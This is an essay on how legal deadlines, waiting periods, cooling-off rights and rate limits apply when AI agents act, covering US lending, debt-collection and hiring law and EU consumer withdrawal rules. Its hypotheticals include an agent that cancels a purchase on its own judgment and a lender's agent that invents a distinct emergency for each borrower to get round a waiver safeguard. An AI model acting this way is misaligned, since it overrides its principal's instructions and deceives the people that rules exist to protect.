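# Legal Deadlines and Waiting Periods as Constraints on AI Agents

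## Time rules in law and what they are for

A time rule is any legal rule that depends on when somebody does something. Some time rules make companies wait before they complete a merger. Others make a government office answer a letter within a month, or let a shopper return a coat within two weeks of receiving it. Lawmakers wrote almost all of them for people, who read, sign, post and telephone at a human pace. Software built on AI models now does many of the same things in seconds, and it is no longer obvious what the waits and limits achieve or who has to follow them.

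Suppose a homeowner asks a bank for a loan secured on the house she lives in, and the bank has software handle the request. The software could check her income, agree the terms, take her electronic signature and send the money within a minute. US federal law delays the last step. Under *§ 1026.23 Right of rescission* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, she may cancel until midnight of the third business day after signing, or after receiving the required papers if that is later. The bank may not pay her anything until then, so a loan signed on a Monday pays out on Friday at the earliest.

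Such software is an AI agent, meaning that it is built on an AI model and takes actions, such as buying, filing or paying, without a person directing each step. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, which in the loan case is the bank. The provider is the company that supplies the agent to the principal. A bank that builds its own agent is both principal and provider. The homeowner might well have an agent too, from a different provider, negotiating against the bank's. Lawyers have long used "agent" for a person with authority to bind somebody else, but an AI agent does not acquire that legal position by sharing the name.

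### Five kinds of time rule

A waiting period forbids an act until a set time has passed, while a deadline requires an act before a set time. A cooling-off right lets a person undo a contract within a set time without giving a reason. A notice period is the time that must pass between telling someone about an act and doing it. A rate limit caps how often a person may do something in a given time. All of them need a trigger event, from which the time is counted.

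| Kind | A real rule | Length | Trigger event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | US pre-merger review, before a large acquisition may go ahead | 30 days | The antitrust authorities receive both companies' filings |
| Deadline | US freedom-of-information law, for a federal agency to decide whether it will release records | 20 working days | The agency receives the request |
| Cooling-off right | EU right of withdrawal from contracts made online, by telephone or away from the trader's premises | 14 days | For services, the day of the contract; for goods, the day the buyer takes possession |
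| Notice period | US notice of plant closings and mass layoffs | 60 days | The employer serves written notice |
| Rate limit | US presumption against frequent debt-collection calls | More than 7 calls in 7 days to one person about one debt | Each call, and any conversation |

All of these periods can vary. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the merger authorities may end the thirty-day wait early or extend it by asking for more documents, and the wait for a cash tender offer (a public offer to buy a company's shares for money) is only fifteen days. The U.S. Court of Appeals' *CREW v. FEC*, a dispute over a request for government records, notes that agencies get thirty working days in "unusual circumstances". It also explains that if an agency misses its deadline, the requester may go to court without first appealing inside the agency.

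The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) gives consumers fourteen days to withdraw from distance and off-premises contracts, and member states may extend this to thirty for some contracts. The U.S. Congress' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* lets an employer give less than sixty days' notice of a layoff if nobody could reasonably have foreseen its cause, though the employer must still give as much notice as it can. A program therefore needs the exceptions as well as the number of days to follow any of these rules.

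These kinds of rules also overlap. The home loan rule combines a cooling-off right for the borrower with a waiting period for the bank. The waiting period is meant to make the cooling-off right useful, since cancelling is much simpler before any money has moved. The pre-merger waiting period begins with a filing, so it closely resembles a notice period. Knowing whom a rule restrains and whom it protects is more important than classifying it correctly.

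### What a delay is for

Every waiting period burdens someone. The homeowner may need the money on Tuesday, and the bank has to keep a finished file open until Friday. Lawmakers accept these burdens for several reasons.

The most familiar purpose of these rules is to give a person time to reconsider, as the three-day rescission period on home loans does. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, is asking whether that period causes unnecessary delay when it follows an earlier wait before signing, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Weighs Changes To TRID Timing And Mortgage Rescission Rules*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2026), which advocates for borrowers, replied that the three days are "a vital protection for consumers who were pressured" into the loan. The reasoning is that sales pressure works at signing and weakens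 once the borrower is at home with the papers. Whether borrowers actually change their minds in the time allowed is an empirical question.

Other delays are meant to help people who had no part in the decision. This purpose is clear from who must receive a layoff notice: the workers or their union, the state office that helps people who lose their jobs, and the chief elected official of the town or county. None of them can veto the layoff, but the delay gives them time to look for work, arrange retraining, plan for a local budget shortfall, or try to talk the employer out of it.

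Congress told the antitrust authorities to demand whatever documents they need to judge whether a merger would break competition law, and the thirty-day wait gives them time to read those documents. The review comes before the merger because stopping two companies from combining is far easier than separating them a year later.

A rate limit serves a different purpose, which is to protect the recipient's capacity, such as one person's patience or the number of filings an office can read in a week. It may hardly delay any single act, since the first telephone call can go out at once. A deadline protects against delay. A person who requests government records loses out if the agency can put off answering until the records no longer matter.

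Most of these rules make one party wait so that another has time. A bank waits so that the borrower can think, and an employer waits so that workers can prepare for a layoff. Speeding up the party that waits does not reduce the time the other party needs. An agent may draw up a layoff list in four seconds, but the people on it will still take weeks to find work. The exception is a rule that makes people wait so that they can reconsider their own decisions, as some American states do with handgun buyers. That wait may still serve a purpose when an agent places the order, because its principal may be acting in anger even though the agent has no temper to lose.

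Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, observed that restrictions on timing were everywhere in law but had received little scholarly attention. They study the constitutional and legislative rules about when a legislature or regulator may act and when its acts take effect. The timing of a law determines when its benefits arrive, and so which groups gain and which lose. On this view a delay is never neutral, and the point extends fairly easily to private dealings. Sixty days' notice of a layoff shifts part of the cost of a closure from workers to the employer. A three-day wait on a home loan favours a borrower who was pushed into it over one who was sure all along and needs the money soon.

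Gersen and Posner argue that timing rules do, and should, serve two purposes. One is to mitigate "deliberative pathologies", the ways a group can decide badly, such as by acting in haste. The other is to reduce agency problems, which arise when one party acts for another and has interests or information of its own, as legislators do when they act for the public. A pause between proposal and law gives the public a chance to see what its representatives are doing.

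That second argument closely fits AI agents. The principal cannot watch every step, the agent may have misread the instruction, and a pause between decision and execution gives somebody a chance to notice the mistake. But this extends a theory about legislatures, and it holds only to the extent that principals use the pause to check. If they don't, the wait delays the action just as much without catching any errors.

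There is also a more formal account of when delay pays. Fagan and Khan, in later work on timing rules, summarise a 2004 model by Parisi and colleagues in which lawmakers put off a rule to the extent that four conditions hold:

- the money spent on making the rule is sunk, meaning that nobody can get it back;
- the legal environment is becoming more certain as time passes;
- the value of having the rule is rising;
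- the benefits of having it right away are small.

The model is again about lawmakers, but its reasoning applies to anyone facing a step that is hard to reverse while information is still coming in. It helps explain where the law imposes waiting periods. A mortgage and a merger are both hard to undo, someone learns something useful during the wait, and a delay of a few days or weeks seldom destroys the deal. Buying a sandwich meets none of these conditions and has no waiting period. The model explains much less about rate limits, which address problems caused by the number of acts, even when each act alone may be harmless.

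### The debt-collection call limit

Some time rules worked partly because people are slow. In *Speed*, Chesterman (2021) gives the example of divorce files, which were public in principle even when they existed only on paper. With one copy in one government office, an employer or a neighbour was very unlikely to find it. Lawyers call this "practical obscurity", and it vanished when the files became searchable online, although nobody had changed the rule on who could read them. Chesterman sees the same threat wherever computers let people do lawful things much faster, such as trading shares or adjusting prices.

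American law bans debt collectors from calling repeatedly with intent to annoy, abuse or harass. Under the CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, a collector is presumed to violate this ban by calling a person about a particular debt more than seven times within seven consecutive days, or by calling within seven days after a conversation with that person about the debt. A collector who stays within both limits is presumed to comply.

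The seven days form a rolling window, which the official commentary illustrates with dates. A collector who first calls on Wednesday, April 1, and calls six more times by Tuesday, April 7, has reached the limit. The collector may call again on Wednesday, April 8, because the first call is no longer in the window. After a conversation on Friday, August 14, the collector can next call on Friday, August 21. The conversation counts even if the debtor made the call.

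Collection Advisor, a trade publication, carries the bureau's clarification that the rule sets only presumptions, not a "limit" or "cap", and evidence can overturn them in either direction. Two unanswered calls within five minutes, or seven in one day, count against a collector who is under the weekly number. A collector who is over it can point to a call that the law required, or to a settlement talk that ended when the line dropped. In both directions, the test assumes that collectors intend the natural consequences of what they do, so a firm has little room to argue that it did not intend the harm its software caused.

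When people made the calls, wages kept most debtors far below seven calls a week, whatever the regulation allowed. AgentCollect's *What Is an AI Voice Agent for Collections?* puts a human collector's output at 60 to 80 calls a day. At 70 a day, a collector with 500 accounts would make 350 calls in a five-day week, or 0.7 per debtor. Calling everyone seven times would take 3,500 calls, or ten weeks. Collection agencies can still single out particular debtors, which is one reason to have a rule. Automatic diallers had removed some of the labour well before AI, but a person still had to do the talking when somebody picked up.

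That restraint is disappearing. Agencies are starting to use automated voice systems that work around the clock and need fewer staff, according to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*. Autocalls' sales page *AI for Debt Collection* advertises more than 500 simultaneous calls at three cents an attempt, against more than five dollars for a call by a human collector. At those prices, the 3,500 calls cost $105 instead of $17,500, and if each unanswered call ties up a line for a minute, 500 lines can make them all in seven minutes. Autocalls and AgentCollect both sell AI callers, so these figures are marketing claims. But even if the true price per attempt were ten times higher, the week's calls would cost $1,050.

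A collector with such a tool also has a reason to use the whole allowance. Autocalls says that 80% of attempts end in voicemail or no answer. If each attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of reaching the debtor, one call a week reaches 20% of debtors and seven reach about 79% (1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.79). When an extra attempt cost five dollars, an agency had to consider whether the sixth and seventh were worth making on a small debt, but at three cents it rarely has to.

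AI callers are less effective than humans at collecting late payments, but they cost so little that agencies still have reason to use them in large numbers. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, by Choi, Huang and colleagues, studied real calls to borrowers who had fallen behind, partly through a randomised experiment, and found AI substantially less effective than human callers. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than borrowers called only by humans. That gap is a reason for an agency to keep some human staff. The results date from 2025, and voice systems have improved since. A more persuasive AI caller would earn more per call, so agencies would have little reason to place fewer calls.

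So the maximum number of weekly calls that avoids a presumption of a violation, which most debtors never came near, can become the usual number. The agency still complies with the same law, but the debtor gets far more calls because the expense of calling no longer provides much of the restraint, and nearly all of it now comes from the presumption. Details of the rule that were harmless when calls were expensive also start to matter. For instance, calls are counted separately for each debt, so a person with three overdue credit cards at one agency could get 21 calls in a week before the presumption arises on any of them.

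The bureau counted only telephone calls, including voicemails delivered without ringing, so text messages and emails don't count toward the seven. A debtor can tell the collector not to use a particular medium, such as email, but the regulation limits how often a collector may write only through its general ban on conduct whose natural consequence is to harass. The commentary applies that ban to the combined effect of all channels, so seven unanswered calls in a week plus a stream of unsolicited emails will probably amount to harassment, even though the calls alone comply. But it gives no figure for how many emails are too many. An email costs an agent less to write and send than a call costs to make, and a debtor who has not already ruled out email can object to the number only after the emails have arrived.

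## Whom a time rule binds and when the clock starts if an agent acts

The limits on debt-collection calls bind collectors, and the three-day wait on home loans binds lenders. Neither rule mentions AI agents, but both usually still apply when a collector or lender uses one. If a bank's agent pays out a loan on Tuesday that should have been held until Friday, the bank has broken the rule, regardless of what it intended the software to do. This is true only if the agent's act has legal effect and counts as the bank's act, and the waiting period still applies.

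### From the agent's act to the principal's duty

Well before today's AI agents existed, American states settled whether a program's acts have legal effect. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its section 14 covers deals between two programs and deals between a program and a person. In the Massachusetts version, the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if nobody knew about or checked what they did. The drafters of the model statute had in mind carmakers whose computers order parts, and online booksellers. Contract law normally requires an intention to make a deal, and the drafters found that intention in the way people program and use the machine.

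The federal E-SIGN Act, in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN has no test for when an action is attributable to that person.

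The Uniform Act follows an old principle that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a fuller rule in July 2024, in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. The Model Law, published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025), binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties to a contract may agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

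Identifying who "uses" the software is easy when a bank runs its own, but harder when a shopper rents an agent from a platform. The guide suggests considering factors such as who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited from the act. The user need not have known what the system was doing at each step. Article 7 also leaves the principal free to pursue the provider, so a bank that must compensate a borrower could still try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent.

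Under article 8, which is optional, the other party to a contract may not rely on an agent's act if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the principal did not expect it. Suppose a supplier's agent is supposed to settle a delivery date but also gives up the supplier's right to thirty days' notice before the customer ends the contract. A customer who had good reason to recognize the mistake could not take advantage of it. But the article governs only what contracting parties can hold each other to, so it would not help a bank explain an early payout to a regulator.

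Time rules still apply when a transaction is automated. Nothing in E-SIGN changes "the content or timing of any disclosure" that other law requires a business to give a consumer. Under Article 10 of the Model Law, a party does not escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule merely because it used an automated system. UNCITRAL considered requiring operators to make sure their systems comply with the law, but dropped the idea as it shifted its focus from operators, who may be outsiders, to the parties to the contract. The principal is therefore responsible if its system fails to observe a waiting period, but the Model Law does not specify how to build software that observes one.

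An AI agent has no legal duties of its own, because it is not a legal person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. It classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery notes in *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024). Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, describes this as the general view of AI agents.

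Some scholars want to change this. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, would recognise systems that can handle unforeseen situations as persons for the purposes of agency law. He notes that the Restatement's position on software covers only programs available "at present", and argues that its drafters were thinking of simple programs that follow fixed instructions. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, respond to the wider movement to treat software like a human representative by arguing that AI agents are fundamentally software, and that engineers should use agency law as a list of harms to prevent. The disagreement matters less for time rules than for many other subjects, because giving the bank's agent legal personality might add a second party with a duty to wait but would not remove the bank's own duty. Legislators could also place duties on the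 agent's design without making it a person.

### Notice that only software has read

Many deadlines and waiting periods start when somebody receives a document. An agent that manages its principal's mail may open, file and even answer the document before the principal knows it exists.

Under section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a person receives an electronic record when it enters a system that she has designated or uses for records of that type, provided that she can retrieve it and the system can process it. Receipt occurs "even if no individual is aware" of it. The drafters compared this to a letter that the addressee never reads, and they wanted to stop people from avoiding receipt by leaving messages on a server. The clock therefore starts on receipt, whether or not a person or software has opened the message.

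The choice of mailbox can affect whether a document counts as delivered. Say the homeowner lets a shopping agent run an email address that she uses only for orders and receipts, and her lender sends the loan papers there. She has not designated or used that address for loan papers, so the lender probably has not delivered them. If one agent handles all her mail at a single address, she can't make that argument. Parties may also agree on a different rule, for instance that a notice arriving overnight counts from nine o'clock on the next working day. Such a clause could fit in the standard terms for companies using automated systems that Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute has not yet approved the draft.

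Where a law requires a business to give a consumer written information, E-SIGN lets the business send it electronically only if she has consented in a way that "reasonably demonstrates" that she can open the type of file used. If her agent opens a test file, that shows the agent can read it, but she may never have logged in herself. A lender that relied on the agent's test might therefore not have delivered the papers for a home loan properly. The borrower's three days to cancel the loan do not begin until the lender has done so, and if they never begin, her right to cancel can last up to three years.

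Other time rules depend on what somebody knows. In *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, DeMott (2003) explains that agency law's doctrine of imputation determines when the law treats a principal as knowing what an agent knows, in dealings with third parties where that knowledge matters. For example, if a property manager learns that a tenant has moved out, the landlord may be unable to deny knowing it.

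Taken literally, imputation does not apply to software, because a program cannot legally be an agent. But a court could reach the same result by treating the program's records as the principal's own and asking what the principal had reason to know from them. When UNCITRAL discussed a rule on this, one suggestion was to infer a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it went into operation. UNCITRAL left the question to judges, because contract law uses intention and knowledge in too many different ways for one rule.

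Whether the clock starts when an agent detects an event or when a person learns of it can change a deadline by days. European data protection law gives a company 72 hours, where feasible, to report a personal data breach to the regulator after becoming aware of it. Suppose a monitoring agent identifies and reports a breach at 2 a.m. on Saturday, and the first employee reads the report at 9 a.m. on Monday. If the clock starts with the agent's report, the deadline is 2 a.m. on Tuesday, which leaves the employee 17 hours. If it starts when she reads the report, the deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday.

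The earlier date seems right where the agent has reported enough for a competent person to conclude that a breach occurred. The later date has some merit, because monitoring software raises false alarms and an alert is not yet knowledge. But a night-shift analyst who reported the same facts would probably have started the clock, and replacing the analyst with software should not give the company two extra days. Using the later date would also reward companies for keeping their staff away from the alerts.

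### What "reasonable time" means for a fast reader

Many rules set no fixed time limit. Under E-SIGN, a consumer's withdrawal of consent to electronic records must take effect within a "reasonable period of time" after the business receives it. American sales law requires a buyer to tell the seller about defective goods within a reasonable time after the buyer discovers or should have discovered the defect. Judges decide what is reasonable from the circumstances, including the use of an agent.

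A business whose software can update a customer's preferences at once will find it hard to justify taking three weeks to act on a withdrawal of consent. The sales rule is less straightforward. Suppose a truckload of fish arrives on Monday, and the buyer's agent receives a temperature log showing that the truck warmed up on the way. The warehouse staff open the crates on Thursday and complain that afternoon. The seller will argue that the buyer should have discovered the problem on Monday. That argument is strong if the buyer installed the agent to check deliveries, but weak if the agent only books loading bays and stores the accompanying files. It would help here to look at how the system was designed and used, as in the suggestion that UNCITRAL left out of its Model Law.

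Under the Model Law's principle of non-discrimination, contracts should not face different legal requirements solely because of automation. Applying one flexible standard to everybody's actual circumstances is compatible with that principle, even if it seems unfair that a company gets less time because it bought better software. A special rule that anyone with an agent must respond in seconds would not be compatible, and it would also ignore the difference between reading information and deciding what to do about it. The time allowed should cover the slowest step the decision needs. The fish buyer's agent can read the log instantly, but somebody may still need to test a sample or get a manager's approval before turning away a whole truckload.

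Sometimes one party must give another a reasonable amount of time. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, consider a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They ask whether the purchase should be final before the customer has had a chance to review it, and how long she should have. The length depends on how soon an ordinary customer looks at her phone, and a few seconds would be useless to someone who is asleep.

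Stern and Greenwood read section 10(2) of the Uniform Act as letting customers reverse an agent's mistakes if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct those mistakes. The provider can't remove this right by contract. Their advice to build in a review step is sensible, but the section may help fewer customers than they suggest. It covers an error that an individual makes when dealing with another person's electronic agent, and she must notify that person promptly once she learns of the error. If she asked for one mug and her own agent ordered 100, it is not obvious that she made the error or that she was dealing with someone else's agent. A European shopper would need the argument less, since she could usually withdraw from the purchase within fourteen days.

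### Whether an agent can waive a wait

A federal rule lets a borrower waive the three-day wait on a home loan only if she has a genuine personal financial emergency. She must give the lender a dated written statement that describes the emergency and expressly waives the right to cancel, and everyone entitled to cancel must sign it. The rule generally forbids printed forms for this purpose.

E-SIGN would normally allow an electronic statement and signature, but the rule leaves it to the consumer to determine that she needs the loan to meet an emergency. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent's performance of an act does not count as the principal's if the law does not allow the principal to delegate it. That provision concerns human agents, but software can hardly have wider powers than a human representative. An agent could reasonably type up what the borrower tells it about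 an emergency, such as a burst boiler. If she has only told it to "get the money as fast as possible", it has no emergency to describe, and a waiver that it wrote and signed should fail.

The ban on printed forms is also a safeguard that AI can defeat without technically violating it. A form makes waiver routine because every borrower signs the same paragraph in the pile of loan papers. Requiring each borrower to write her own statement used to prevent this. A lender's AI agent can now write a different, plausible emergency for every borrower in a second or two, so the statements all differ even though none is really the borrower's own. A court that looked only for identical wording would miss these waivers.

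Under US age-discrimination law, an employer may offer a departing worker aged forty or over extra money in return for a promise not to sue for age discrimination. The worker must have at least 21 days to consider the offer, or 45 if it is part of a group programme, and then seven days after signing to revoke it. She can sign before the 21 days are up, even without an emergency, as long as she does so knowingly and voluntarily and the employer has not induced her to by fraud, threats to withdraw the offer or better terms for signing early. Nobody can shorten the seven days, even by agreement.

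An agent can therefore shorten the first period for the worker, but not the second. If it explains the offer to her on the first day and she decides to accept, she may sign that day, but the release still cannot take effect until the seven-day revocation period ends. If the agent signs without showing her the document, she still has a chance during the seven days to find out and revoke. She might also challenge the release later, since the statute requires her own waiver to be knowing and voluntary and puts the burden of proving this on whoever relies on it, usually the employer. A careful employer would want evidence that she read the document herself.

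The fixed seven-day period suits agents better than the home loan waiver because an employer's software only has to count days, while a lender's software would have to decide whether an emergency is genuine. But the fixed period also means that a worker who really needs the money tomorrow can't have it.

### A job applicant and the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Hiring software raises most of these problems at once. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer uses a background report from an outside company to make an employment decision. Before rejecting an applicant even partly because of the report, the employer must give her a copy of it and a written description of her rights. The purpose is to let her point out mistakes, such as a conviction that belongs to someone with the same name.

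The Act sets no number of days for her reply. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission described five days as reasonable in a 1997 letter, which does not bind courts, and many employers wait five business days. Suppose an employer has set its agent to do the same:

1. At 9:00 on Monday the report arrives, showing a fraud conviction, and the agent marks the applicant for rejection.
2. At 9:01 the agent emails her the report, the description of her rights and a warning that the employer intends to reject her.
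3. On Thursday evening she sees the email and replies that the conviction is not hers.
4. On the Tuesday of the following week, after five full business days, the employer may make its decision. If it rejects her because of the report, it must send a second notice, which names the company that supplied the report and explains how to dispute it.

The agent may form its view within a second of reading the report, because the Act requires the first notice from an employer that *intends* to reject somebody. The wait applies to the rejection. The employer must observe the wait even if a provider runs the software, because the employer uses the report to decide whom to hire.

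The words "in part" matter more when software makes the assessment. A human recruiter may reject an applicant for lack of experience before opening the background report. An agent that combines the report with forty other facts in a single score has used the report for every applicant it scores, even if it carried little weight. The employer's safest course is to have the agent send the notice whenever the report lowered the score of an applicant it proposes to reject.

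The applicant in the example sees the email late, perhaps because her own job-hunting agent manages her inbox and files the message under "applications". If a court borrowed the Uniform Act's rule on receipt, she would count as having received it on Monday morning. By Thursday evening, only Friday and Monday would remain of her five business days. The employer could reasonably ask her to confirm that she has seen the notice, and give her more time if she hasn't. An automatic reply from her agent would not confirm this, since it shows only that the message arrived.

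Even five full days may not be enough to correct the report, because the background-check company generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. She can tell the employer that the record is wrong long before she can prove it. The Act does not require the employer to wait for the result, but the five days would hardly give her a real chance to respond if the agent ignored her email. Her reply reaches the employer when it enters the mailbox the employer uses for applications, even if no staff member notices it. Someone, or some part of the software, therefore has to check that mailbox before the rejection goes out and pass her reply to a person who can change the outcome.

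The agent also has to keep the job open. If it passes the candidate over because of the report and hires the next one on Wednesday, it has already denied her the job, even if it holds her rejection letter until the following Tuesday.

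## Cooling-off rights when an agent makes the purchase

A European who buys something online has fourteen days to cancel. The sale goes through at once, whereas the job applicant's five days require the employer to wait, so a shopping agent can buy at full speed without breaking any rule. But the right helps only buyers who know they have bought something and act in time, and someone who has handed their shopping over to software may not know about the purchase.

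### When the fourteen days begin

The right comes from the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive (Directive 2011/83). When a consumer withdraws, the trader must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery within fourteen days of being told, but may keep the money until the goods arrive or she proves that she has sent them. She has fourteen days to send them back and normally pays the return postage. She also pays for any loss of value if she handled the goods more than necessary to see what they are and how they work, so she may owe money for a coat she wore to a wedding but not for one she only tried on.

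For goods, the cooling-off period starts when the consumer, or someone she has named other than the carrier, takes physical possession. Software can't do that, so automation affects this trigger less than most. The delivery also alerts a consumer who has forgotten that her agent might be buying things. If one order arrives in several parcels, the period starts with the last of them. If the contract is for regular deliveries over a set time, it starts with the first.

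The way an agent places an order can affect its principal's right to cancel, and she may never notice. Suppose she asks it to keep her supplied with coffee. Separate monthly orders would give her a new fourteen-day cancellation period with each delivery, while a twelve-month subscription would give her only one, starting with the first delivery. If the subscription is 5% cheaper, an agent that compares only prices will choose it, even though it gives her a weaker right to cancel.

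Cooling-off rights are harder to use for services and downloads, because the period starts on the day of the contract and no delivery alerts the buyer. If an agent takes out a cloud storage plan on the 1st and its principal first sees the charge on her card statement on the 20th, the ordinary period has already ended. The Portuguese consumer association DECO raised this problem in its *Position Paper DFA* (2025), which argues that people who deal with chatbots and virtual assistants are too often unaware that they have made a contract.

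Some purchases carry no right of withdrawal, including goods made to the buyer's specifications, food that spoils quickly, purchases at public auctions, and hotel rooms or hire cars booked for particular dates. A small decision by an agent can therefore remove the right. If the agent that bought 100 self-heating mugs had also accepted the shop's offer to engrave them with the principal's name for free, even a European buyer would probably have to keep them all.

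### The notice, the consent and the button

Before the sale, the trader must tell the consumer about the right of withdrawal, its time limit and how to use it. If the trader doesn't, the withdrawal period lasts twelve months longer. If the trader supplies the information during those months, the consumer has fourteen days from receiving it to withdraw. Someone who signed up for broadband in early March without this information could therefore cancel until the middle of the following March. If the company sent it in June, the customer could cancel until fourteen days after it arrived.

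The trader must provide this information to the consumer "in a clear and comprehensible manner", and must be able to prove that it did. A notice that reaches the mailbox she uses for purchases should count, read or unread, as it would under the American rule on receipt. A notice sent only to the agent, over a direct link between two computer systems, is more doubtful. The directive separately requires the trader to confirm the contract on a "durable medium", which lets the consumer keep information addressed to her and look it up later. An entry in an agent's working memory that disappears when the task ends would not qualify. A trader who sent the notice nowhere else would struggle to prove that the consumer had received it, and would risk the extra twelve months.

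A consumer who pays for digital content, such as a film or a video course, loses the right to withdraw once the supply begins, but only if she has expressly agreed to an immediate start, she has acknowledged that she will lose the right as a result, and the trader has confirmed this on a durable medium. Online shops usually collect the agreement and the acknowledgement with a tick box, which an agent can tick in a fraction of a second.

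It is unsettled whether an agent's tick counts as the buyer's acknowledgement that she will lose her cooling-off right. The directive leaves general contract law to the member states, where people can ordinarily let someone else buy things for them. If a woman can have her brother buy a course and start it at once, it seems odd that she can't have software do the same. But the acknowledgement exists so that a person learns she is about to lose a right, and nobody learns this when software ticks the box. The second argument seems stronger if the agent relies on a general setting she chose months earlier, before she knew which purchases would end the right. It is much weaker if she told the agent to buy this course and start it tonight, knowing that she would then lose the right.

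The seller carries most of the risk. If the consent is invalid, the consumer owes nothing for what the seller has already supplied. A seller who let an agent tick the consent box for a €40 course might have to refund the €40 after the buyer has watched every lesson. The same question arises for services, but with less at stake. A consumer who expressly asks for a service to begin within the fourteen days and then withdraws pays for the part she has used. For a €360 annual broadband contract cancelled after ten days, that is about €10. If she made no such request, she pays nothing.

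The rule on order buttons raises the largest doubt. An online trader must make sure that the consumer "explicitly acknowledges" that her order obliges her to pay, and any order button must be labelled to say so. Otherwise, the contract does not bind her. An agent that orders through a direct data link does not use a button. If a court held that the agent's order contained no acknowledgement by the consumer, the contract would not bind her, so she would not need to withdraw within fourteen days.

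Since 19 June 2026, a trader who makes contracts through an online interface has had to offer consumers a withdrawal function, under an article that Directive 2023/2673 added to the Consumer Rights Directive. The trader must label it "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, display it prominently and keep it available throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer gives or confirms her name, the contract concerned and an electronic address, then presses a second button to confirm the withdrawal. The trader must then send her an acknowledgement with the date and time.

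An agent has all of these details, so it can easily complete the process. If its principal told it to cancel, the withdrawal should count, since any unequivocal statement of her decision is enough. The dated acknowledgement also helps her, because the consumer has to prove she withdrew.

A withdrawal that the consumer never asked for is more troublesome. Suppose her agent decides on its own that a coat is overpriced and cancels the purchase. The trader sees a correct name and order number and has no reason to doubt them. Under the attribution rule in UNCITRAL's Model Law, the withdrawal would probably count as hers, and she would have to buy the coat again at the current price. The second button protects against accidental clicks but doesn't stop software from pressing both buttons within the same second.

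### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation with articles on shopping agents. According to its explanatory memorandum, it would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with rules that apply directly in all member states, and would add new rules on matters such as manipulative website design and subscriptions. The law firm William Fry explains the articles on agents in *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026).

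Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including making contracts, without needing human intervention. The explanatory recitals confirm that this covers AI systems that work under human oversight. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the law firm Bristows reads the definition as independent of the one in the EU's AI Act, so it could also cover simpler tools, such as a program that reorders washing powder by a fixed rule.

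Article 26 would apply to any trader that makes such a system available to consumers, whether it is a shop's own assistant or an independent agent that buys from many shops. On first use, the consumer would have to choose between three levels of autonomy:

- she confirms every contract that the agent proposes;
- she confirms only those that meet criteria she has set, such as a price above a certain amount;
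- she confirms nothing, and the agent makes contracts alone.

The consumer could change her choice at any time, and the trader would have to record it for her on a durable medium. Whenever the agent asks for confirmation, it would first have to show her the main facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity.

At every level, if the agent's provider is paid for proposing the contract or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get her confirmation. Legal 500 points out that an agent funded by commissions would therefore have to ask each time, while one funded by subscriptions could act alone. Article 26 excludes financial services, and Article 27 would relax information duties where both sides of a transaction are automated.

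None of this is law yet. The Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the rules would apply twelve months after the act enters into force. A breach of the new duties would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, and in large cross-border cases the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

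The recitals state that consumers keep all their rights when they use an agent, even a fully autonomous one, so the fourteen-day withdrawal period would still protect them. A companion proposal to simplify consumer rules would amend the Consumer Rights Directive. The European Commission describes the changes as "targeted amendments" that reduce burdens on traders while maintaining consumer protection. That description does not make clear whether any of them affects withdrawal, so a company that builds withdrawal into its software should track the companion proposal at least as closely as the act.

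Confirmation shows a person the price before the contract is made. At the third level there is usually no confirmation, so a person might not look at the purchase until the withdrawal period. At the second level, a shopper who asks to confirm everything above €50 will not hear about a €9.99 subscription, and she is likely to overlook it until the fourteen days have passed. A provider could easily close this gap by telling her about every contract on the day the agent makes it.

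Another part of the proposal would help with subscriptions. A free trial would become a paid contract only if the consumer expressly confirmed this at the end, according to Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, in *Digitalregeln*, a set of expert reactions (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026). Busch approves, but regrets that the rule would not cover trials that cost a symbolic euro. The rule also brings back the question of the tick box, because if a fully autonomous agent gave the confirmation, the trial could become a paid subscription without the consumer noticing, as can happen with automatic renewal today.

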